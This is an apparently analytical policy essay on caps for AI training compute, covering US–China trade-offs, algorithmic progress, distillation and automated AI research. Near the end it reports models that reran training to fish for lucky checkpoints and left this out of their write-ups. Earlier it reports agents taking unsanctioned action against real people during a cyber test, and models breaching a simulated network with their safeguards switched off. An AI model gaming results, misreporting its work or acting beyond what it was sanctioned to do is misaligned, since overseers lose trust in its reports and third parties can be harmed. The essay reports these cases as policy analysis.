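In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10^25 FLOP as a typical initial ceiling in regulatory proposals and 10^20 FLOP a second as a typical limit on a cluster, but they don't argue for a number of their own. The cluster limit would allow about 100,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed, whereas Scher and colleagues allow 16 outside monitored facilities. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, sets a much higher training cap of 10^27 FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

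The caps are low as a precaution. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also want a margin because better methods will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced navies to scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already had, though their draft would not require anyone to delete a model.

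The paper proposing the cap describes many near-frontier models of 2025 as only slightly above it, citing DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Both used unusually little compute for near-frontier models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, a leading American model from the same year, is 4.6 × 10^26, or 460 times the cap. The largest American developers would therefore have had to make a much larger reduction.

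### What today's models use

The application models in the next table are research systems whose developers published how many chips they used and for how long. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 TPU v3 cores for about eleven days, and its GraphCast weather model on 32 TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained the main part of GAIA-1, which generates driving scenes, on 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips for fifteen days. OpenVLA, a model for controlling robot arms, started from an existing language model and trained on 64 A100s for two weeks. The table assumes that these chips ran at half their peak speed. For ESM3, which designs new proteins, the developers reported the training FLOP directly.

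The first row shows a hypothetical but ordinary fine-tune, in which a bank trains an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own records.

Three technical reports describe some of the smaller general models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a 0.9-billion-parameter model for devices with little memory. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) covers a model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time.

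| Model | Purpose or origin | Training FLOP | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's fine-tune | Office assistant | 2 × 10^19 | Invented example |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | 4 × 10^21 | Chip time |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | 10^22 | Chip time |
| GAIA-1 (2023) | Driving | 10^22 | Chip time |
| OpenVLA (2024) | Robotics | 10^22 | Chip time, without the base model |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B (2026) | General, small devices | 3 × 10^22 | Parameters and tokens |
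| AliceAI 80B (2026) | General | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | General, Japan | 5 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| ESM3 (2024) | Protein design | 1.1 × 10^24 | Developers' figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | General, China | 2.5 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| A.X K2 (2026) | General, South Korea | 3.5–7 × 10^24 | Chip time |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | General, China | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
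| Kimi K3 (2026) | General, China | about 2 × 10^25 | Parameters, with tokens assumed |
| Doubao-pro | General, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-4-Plus | General, China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | General, US | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 (2025) | General, US | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

Most of the specialised models used 10^22 FLOP or less, so even the strictest proposal would barely affect them. But these are fairly old research models, and companies have bigger budgets. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, an AI news site and not a strong source, reports that Huawei committed 80 billion yuan ($11.7 billion) in April 2026 to training AI for cars. If Huawei spent 1% of that on H100-class chips at 2025 prices, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

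Biology and video models are the other exceptions. ESM3, a biology model, is just over the strictest cap. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP, but it suspected that video generators from OpenAI and Google had passed that level. It couldn't rule out that two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, had passed it too.

The compute estimates for the largest Chinese training runs are uncertain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion active parameters, and the table's estimate is based on the assumption that Moonshot trained the model on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus are older and weaker than either model but probably took more computation. A reasonable guess for the largest Chinese run is between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

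There is less evidence on American training runs. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary in mid-2026, a year after its release. Epoch AI also finds that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have been slower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, and that OpenAI broke that pattern. However, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) repeats rumours of an Anthropic model with ten trillion parameters and says that other American companies are working on models of that size. So 5 × 10^26 FLOP is best read as a minimum for the largest American run.

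### A cap at 10^24

At this level, the cap binds every serious developer of general models in both countries, South Korea's national project, and a few biologists.

Few applications would be lost at first. Factories and clinics could go on using DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The allowance of 10^23 FLOP for post-training is also generous for ordinary work, at about five thousand times what the bank's fine-tune needs.

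The allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training is too small to keep a large model up to date. For V4-Pro, it covers about 340 billion tokens, or 1% of what DeepSeek trained it on. After several years, Chinese firms would be running models with outdated knowledge, supplemented by small updates and web searches. They could also train new models under the cap, but these would start well behind. V4-Flash, which took two and a half times as much computation as the draft allows for a new model, gives some idea of the loss. DeepSeek reports that with enough time to think, Flash performs about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were leading American models in late 2025. It also matches V4-Pro on several tests of agents, but falls behind on the more difficult ones. Economic planners would notice that loss because China's adoption targets depend on agents.

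China would lose more by giving up frontier progress. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best American models, and scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind at release. Chinese developers can hope to close such a gap while both sides keep training. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would preserve it, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained, most of which are closed. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, but officials in Beijing could easily see the same plan as preserving that lead. In that case, the plan would fail China's own test for limits, whether or not it passed the cost test.

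The monitored band would also cover many ordinary commercial models. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* is meant for low-cost devices, yet training it took nearly three times the FLOP at which monitoring starts. Under the draft, a Chinese phone maker that trained a similar model would need an American inspector's signature. Inspectors would have to sign off on many such models. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various thresholds, but warned that the true number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher, and the monitored band starts at 10^22. The draft permits exemptions for self-driving, medicine and other uses deemed safe, but a small general model for phones doesn't obviously fall under any of them.

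China would keep some control over the cap on training compute. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, and each could veto a change to the cap. The head of the technical body could lower it in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both governments agreed. Because the United States would also have a veto, China could not raise the cap by itself to train larger models. China could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, according to MIRI, but during that year the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

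### A cap near the largest Chinese run

If negotiators set the cap at 4 × 10^25, every Chinese model in the table would be legal, and China would lose almost no applications. American companies would have to return to a level of training compute they had passed by early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released that February, used 6.4 × 10^25.

Even at the lower ceiling of 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, a cap would have bound mostly American developers. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above that level by mid-2025, only four were Chinese. V4-Pro's main training run used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the ceiling, although post-training may have taken the total over it.

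A cap at 4 × 10^25 would soon constrain Chinese developers. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro. A successor that doubled the number again and trained on the same amount of text would use almost exactly as much compute as the cap allows. Moonshot also has a reason to go further. According to genaiassembling, the company argues in its K3 report that open models have grown too little and will keep falling further behind the best closed models unless developers do more pre-training.

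China would therefore lose mostly frontier progress, and the loss would fall on a few companies within about one model generation. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories might accept this, especially since the United States would be giving up far more. But it would also have to face Alibaba and Moonshot, whose ambitions go beyond factories. The limit would restrict both countries, at least for new training, which makes this level easier to present as equal treatment than either of the others.

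The United States seems unlikely to agree to a cap on training compute now. The most advanced laboratories would have to give up increasing training compute, a method that has worked well for them for years, while their Chinese competitors would lose one or two planned models.

### A cap near the largest American run

A cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not require China to give up any applications or planned frontier progress today. Its largest training runs would have to grow about twelvefold to reach the cap, which would take 19 months at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds at the frontier.

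A cap set at the largest known training run would constrain American companies on their next large run, and they may already have passed that level. If the largest actual run is ten times bigger than the largest known one, the cap would restrict them more without restricting China any further. Chinese developers could meanwhile keep training larger models until they caught up. The cap that burdens China least is therefore the one an American negotiator would find hardest to defend at home.

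Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP partly avoids this problem, because it leaves American developers some room to increase training compute if the known figures are roughly accurate. If the trend in training compute is a better guide, their largest training runs already exceed this cap also.

### How a shortage of chips makes a high cap free

Chinese developers may take much longer than 19 months to reach 5 × 10^26, because they have trouble buying the chips needed for growth on that scale. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). After K3's release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the chips to serve them. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

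Domestic chips help, but less with training than with inference. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies, and its best guess was that they use domestic chips fairly often to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Meituan, a delivery company, may be an important exception. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Cunningham set out to check in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

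If the claim is true and each accelerator does half the work of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, again at half of peak speed, the cluster would need 37 days for a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 15 months, well past the nine months after which Epoch AI thinks a run stops being worthwhile. A company with this cluster would therefore reach the lower cap fairly soon but could ignore the higher one.

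A training compute cap that a state cannot reach does not affect its present plans, no matter how likely the state thinks frontier AI is to matter. The cap's only burdens are inspection and the loss of freedom to change course.

That freedom might be worth more than the shortage suggests. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* cites a figure of 1,882 exaflops for all of China's AI computing, or 1.9 × 10^21 operations a second, and questions whether chips were ever what held China back. The numerical precision behind that figure is unclear, so a conversion to H100s could be well off. But if the figure is right and the chips run at half speed, all of them together could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six days, and a tenth of them could do it in two months. Even a tenth would be hard to devote to a single run, because the chips are of different types, sit in many data centres and are needed to answer customers'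 questions. A government that wanted a giant model badly enough could try to gather them in one place, though that would do some harm to the applications it has been promoting, and a cap would take that option away.

K3's performance also raised doubts about how much the shortage matters. Days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Early assessments then put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8, though still behind the top American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers use their chips well, though not that they have more of them. It also suggests that a high cap would restrict China even less, since a developer that gets close to the frontier with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has less need for 5 × 10^26.

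Because of the shortage, the cap's effect also depends on export controls. Xi reportedly asked for looser controls on chips in September 2026. If Washington agreed, Chinese companies could train larger models sooner, and a cap that had not affected them during the shortage would start to restrict them. American negotiators therefore have a reason to get a cap signed before they relax the controls. Chinese negotiators have a reason to ask for the chips in the same agreement, because Chinese companies could use them for inference even if the cap were never raised.

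## Dangerous capabilities that a training cap does not stop

Kimi K3 reached the level of strong American models with perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Such efficiency is a problem for a training compute cap, which limits only one of the things that make a model capable. A cap passes the constraint test only if, for as long as the treaty lasts, dangerous abilities need more training compute than it allows.

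Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a training cap works only if advanced models require large clusters that inspectors can watch, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless. Barnett helped write the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap, so these concerns come from a supporter of the cap.

Under a fixed cap, developers can still improve their methods and data, do more post-training, let a model work longer on each task, or train it on a stronger model's outputs. They might also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract inspectors. Barnett thinks this could require further monitoring.

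### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10^24 this year. A treaty might depend on this factor, but published central estimates of it range from about 3 to about 60 per year.

The best-known low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for how well a model predicts text:

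L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error on the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues treat a newer model as if its N and D were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially with the year. The gain was equivalent to using about 3 times as many FLOP each year.

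Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first-named author, got the high figure more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten standard tests. For each of several scores, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute requirement was falling. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

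Ho later collected these and other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI post that gives its author's views rather than the organisation's. The brackets in the table show 95% ranges, except in the last two rows, which show 80% ranges.

| Estimate | Times per year | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Statistical model, pre-training only |
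| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 (2 to 40) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (2 to 50) | Statistical model; other methods in the same paper gave 10 and 20 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 or 57; overall guess 20 (2 to 200) | Cheapest model at each score |
| Ho's personal best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | Judgement, with post-training included |

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Scher's data include those models, and most of the gain from training them to reason counts as progress.

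Scher also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match a capability that somebody has already reached. This is different from how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed amount of computation. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

The rest of the variation is noise, and there is a lot of it. Grok 3, the first model in Scher's data to score 45, used an enormous amount of computation. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less. The trend line for that score therefore shows the computation needed falling 30,000-fold a year, although no discovery that week had cut it tenfold. Excluding that line lowers the weighted average from 57-fold a year to about 25-fold.

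A commenter under Scher's post suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one other oversized model. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average came out at 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter conceded the point but not that the method was reliable, and added that newer models may do well partly because their developers train for the tests. The two then forecast how far the cost of matching one DeepSeek model would fall in a year. Scher expected a 20-fold drop and the commenter about a 13-fold one.

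*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put algorithmic progress at roughly 3x or 4x a year. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because one figure is Epoch AI's older estimate for training, one is a guess by Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models, which is a different quantity.

The statistical models also have weaknesses. In the Epoch AI post, Ho concedes having assumed in one paper that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false and could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too fast. The evidence is too imprecise for a single figure, but it fairly supports a rate of several times a year, and 3 is near the bottom of the range that the recent data support.

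Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, what matters most at first is how quickly capped runs can match the much larger models that already exist. After that, nobody has a stronger model to copy, so progress is probably slower. A cap at the level of the largest American run leaves little to catch up with, so the slower rate would apply almost from the start.

### A cap that has to fall

If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP does today. To hold capability at what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap to 10^24 / 243, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

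The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column shows how long it would be before a run within a fixed cap of 10^24 could match what a run of 5 × 10^26, the largest known, achieves today.

| Progress per year | Cap needed after 2 years | Cap needed after 5 years | Years until 10^24 matches today's 5 × 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 5.7 |
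| 10 times | 10^22 | 10^19 | 2.7 |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^17 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 3 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.5 |

The five-year figure in the bottom row is not credible, because it implies that a single H100 could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 model in about a second. A rate measured over two or three hectic years won't last for five more. But even the first row is awkward for a treaty meant to last decades.

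A higher training cap restrains much less because gains in training efficiency offset it sooner. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, near the size of the largest Chinese one, would match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 2.3 years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would take 13 months.

A falling cap also eventually restricts ordinary applications. If a cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, it falls below the training compute of a small model for cheap phones after a little over three years. It falls below that of the driving and weather models a year later, and that of AlphaFold 2 after five years in total. If the cap shrinks by a factor of 10 each year, it falls below all of these within two and a half years.

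This harms applications less than it seems to, because their developers benefit from better methods too. If weather modelling improves as fast as the cap falls, a laboratory can still train today's weather model in five years. But the estimates above all concern language models, and much of their improvement came from better text, which does not help a weather model. A laboratory whose methods improved more slowly than the cap fell could no longer retrain its existing models, and even one that kept pace could never train better ones.

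The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall as well. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about three days to reach 4 × 10^21. To keep the two-year margin, inspectors would have to track any machine with more than a fifteenth of an H100's computing power, which would include many gaming graphics cards. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, and he considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

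Scher and colleagues would let the members lower the cap later, but China has a veto, so it would have to agree to each reduction even though its phone makers would lose by it. The members could slow the fall in the training compute needed for dangerous capabilities by restricting research into better methods. Barnett thinks restraint would need some such restriction to last more than a few months.

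A state that signs a falling cap doesn't know how long its application developers will have room under it. They have several years if the cap falls by a factor of 3 each year, but less than two if it falls by a factor of 20. The burden of a fixed cap is much easier to estimate, but the cap loses its effect unnoticed while it is still in force.

### Post-training, longer inference and stronger teachers

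Post-training can add a lot of capability with little computation. In Epoch AI's collection, single post-training techniques usually gave gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, and the first reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about 10 times more. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth of the computation of pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data. A cap on large runs barely restricts post-training, and even the draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP allows a good deal of it.

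The gap became a current policy issue at the end of November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so more capable pre-trained models have lower perplexity. An advantage over a FLOP cap is that nobody has to keep tightening the limit as methods improve, because it applies to the result of pre-training rather than the computation used.

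Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but list several ways to evade the limit. For example, a developer could build an excellent model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass the limit. Auditors would catch this, but perhaps not a subtler trick. Their more serious worry also applies to FLOP caps. They find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit. The three are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, and they offer this as a judgement without experimental support. A cap's value depends most on whether they are right, because if they are,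 a cap on new pre-training comes too late.

Longer inference is another way to do more with the same training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and beat the older one on the tests. It also cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens before answering, at about the same cost per token. Some of the compute saved in training had moved to inference, which a training cap does not cover.

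Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need big clusters, which inspectors would be watching anyway. That is possible, but prices so far are evidence against it. Scher cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If a task costs that little, a criminal or a ministry can easily afford to let the model think ten times longer.

Distillation also gets more capability out of a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but a cap on single runs would exclude it too, and the teachers would stay in use under the draft treaty. A laboratory could therefore use 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the outputs of a model trained with several hundred times more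 compute.

Drafters could close this gap by adding the teacher's training FLOP to the pupil's. Any new model that had learned from a large American one would then be over the cap. But inspectors would have to know where the training text came from, and Scher notes that public information often does not reveal whether a developer used distillation. The rule would also hurt an application-focused state most, because distillation is a cheap way to get a capable small model for a factory or a phone.

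### Whether existing models are safe to run

A training cap sacrifices few applications mainly because it does not restrict inference. This relies on Barnett's explicit premise that members can allow inference on existing systems because those systems are not catastrophically dangerous.

He uses that phrase broadly, to cover a model that can cause catastrophic harm directly, one that can substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. The breadth is sensible, since a thief or a government can modify a model after stealing it, but it makes the premise much harder to satisfy.

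In August 2026, the month Barnett's paper came out, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Incident Report*, about a routine cyber test that went wrong in July. The institute had given AI agents a security challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of finding it, and nothing catastrophic happened. But these were existing models, which a training cap would have left running.

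The December evidence is more worrying. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, and no model had completed a much weaker test network until April.

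Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Thesis9 is right that the result doesn't show that a customer could get the public version to break into a real company's network.

The missing defenders and the head start are reasons to think that the models are less capable than the score suggests. The safeguards matter less for a treaty, because OpenAI can remove them, as can anyone who steals the parameters and retrains the model. A treaty has to deal with what the trained model can do when its owner wants it to. By that standard, the claim that existing models are harmless looks doubtful for cyberattacks. It isn't clearly false, because breaking into one undefended network is far from a catastrophe.

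The premise may be weaker for AI research. If Larsen and his co-authors are right that post-training could turn an existing model into a superhuman researcher, that model already meets Barnett's definition, because somebody could modify it to help develop a dangerous model. By Barnett's account, members would then have to monitor inference too.

### Why a trained model is hard to contain

Barnett thinks preventing a dangerous model is far easier than containing one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips in one place, which is hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. They also fit in the memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s, so a group could run such a model on a cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

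Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can't prove to anyone else that every copy is gone. Developers normally make many copies during training, on different chips and at different stages, and someone may have moved one off-site before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and points out that the developer is best placed to smuggle a copy out. If the developer has already published the parameters, an agreement to delete the model is useless.

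To contain a dangerous model, members would have to look for forbidden work on every chip that could run it, or check that each chip ran only approved models. If they did not trust those checks, they could switch the chips off and let the other side confirm it. These measures would be ruinous for a state focused on AI applications, because its chips spend most of their time serving customers. The state would also have foreign inspectors in its inference data centres, even though the training cap was meant to leave inference alone.

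China does not own the two Astra models, but an American model could still lead to inspections of Chinese inference if someone stole the model, or if the United States accepted monitoring at home and demanded the same abroad. If one of China's own open-weight models turned out to be dangerous, China could not recall the released weights.

### What a six-week training delay achieves

Anthropic has recently tried a very mild form of restraint on training. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had put off training its next model. In the part of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.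 He calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic postponed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep using existing models to look for better methods, and the postponed run can presumably start in January with whatever they find. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe a similar effect under a different proposal, in which companies would wait before using each new model in their own research. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind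 the new one. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so their result explains the few-day estimate but doesn't independently confirm it.

The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI research will speed itself up, which nobody can yet check against events. Lifland thinks the simulation understates the delay a little. It also concerns a single company that still intends to do the run, whereas a cap would forbid the run and apply to everyone. So it would be wrong to conclude that a cap yields two days of delay for every six weeks it lasts. The estimate is still evidence against the hope that holding up large training runs is enough by itself while laboratories carry on with everything else.

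Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because six weeks is a long time to give a competitor but can make almost no difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model.

### What a cap still does

A cap removes one of the two main sources of growth, increases in training compute, but leaves the other, improvements in methods. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, an uncapped developer gains a factor of 15 each year, while a developer who has reached a fixed cap gains a factor of 3. After two years, their gains are 225 and 9. If methods improve tenfold a year, the two-year gains are 2,500 and 100. Because the capped developer's gains are still large in both cases, a fixed cap slows dangerous progress rather than stopping it.

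The cap may also slow improvement in the methods themselves, because some improvements are worth more in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from taking a few such ideas to larger scales, developers who can't scale up won't get it. The same research estimates progress at 10^23 FLOP at 2.23 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 55, compared with 243 at 3 times a year.

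This is encouraging for caps, but the experiment stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the other five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks that better data explain this more easily. A cap does not stop developers from improving their data.

A training cap also weakens distillation, though only gradually. A student model can approach its teacher's performance with little compute, but copying alone won't take it far beyond that level. If nobody may train a larger teacher, the best existing models set a rough ceiling on what distillation can achieve.

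Larsen and his co-authors raise a different objection, that methods discovered under a limit accumulate unused. Someone could steal them, or a developer could apply them all at once when the limit ends and return close to the old trend. They still favour a limit. They think the accumulation is a net harm only if the rapid progress afterward does more damage than the earlier delay did good, and that members could avoid this rapid progress by lifting the limit slowly or not at all.

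An application-focused state has a selfish reason to want a training cap early. While existing models are still fairly harmless, members can cap training and let everyone run inference freely. Once somebody has trained a model that is too dangerous to run freely, a cap on further training doesn't protect anyone from that model, and the remaining options all involve monitoring the chips that run the state's applications.

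## Restrictions on automating AI research

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as researchers find better methods, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. Restrictions on automating AI research would limit how much of it they do. Some proposals would ban whole lines of research, which would hurt Chinese developers badly. Others would require companies to use most of their chips to serve customers, which is roughly what Beijing already wants its companies to do.

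### From coding help to a closed loop

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development (R&D) into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They count any use of AI in this work as automation, so automation comes in degrees.

At the lowest level of automation, a researcher has an idea and a coding tool writes the program to test it. With more automation, an agent runs the experiment overnight, restarts it when a machine fails and summarizes the results by morning. Further along, AI also proposes ideas and picks the promising ones, while people set the general direction and check the results. In a closed loop, AI systems do all of this without needing a person to approve or understand the work, and they train their own successor, which then takes over the research.

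The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, uses a milestone between these extremes. An AI system counts as an Automated Coder once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its forecasters' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

Fully automated AI research could shorten the time that other limits stay useful. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, developers working under a cap of 10^24 FLOP need 5.7 years to match what the largest known training run achieves today. If automated researchers made the same progress ten times as fast, it would take about seven months. All of that progress could happen between governments' annual reviews of the cap.

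The tenfold speed is hypothetical, and a loop might also fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. A more capable model does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces a still more capable model. In an invented example, a 10% gain in capability yields 30% more research work, but total effort might rise by only 15% because experiments also need chips. The loop speeds up if that effort produces another capability gain of 12%, since each gain is then larger than the last, and fades if the gain is 6%.

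### How far automation has gone

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

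The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the usual variation between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

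These tasks also have checkable answers, unlike much of research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested the whole research process at once. Two models each had to invent a new post-training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to a hundred chips for thirty hours, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments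 and decide when to stop.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that and excluded gains from repeated runs. The remaining gain apparently came from techniques it had already learned. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model's write-up was open about this, so a person would have to check everything they produced.

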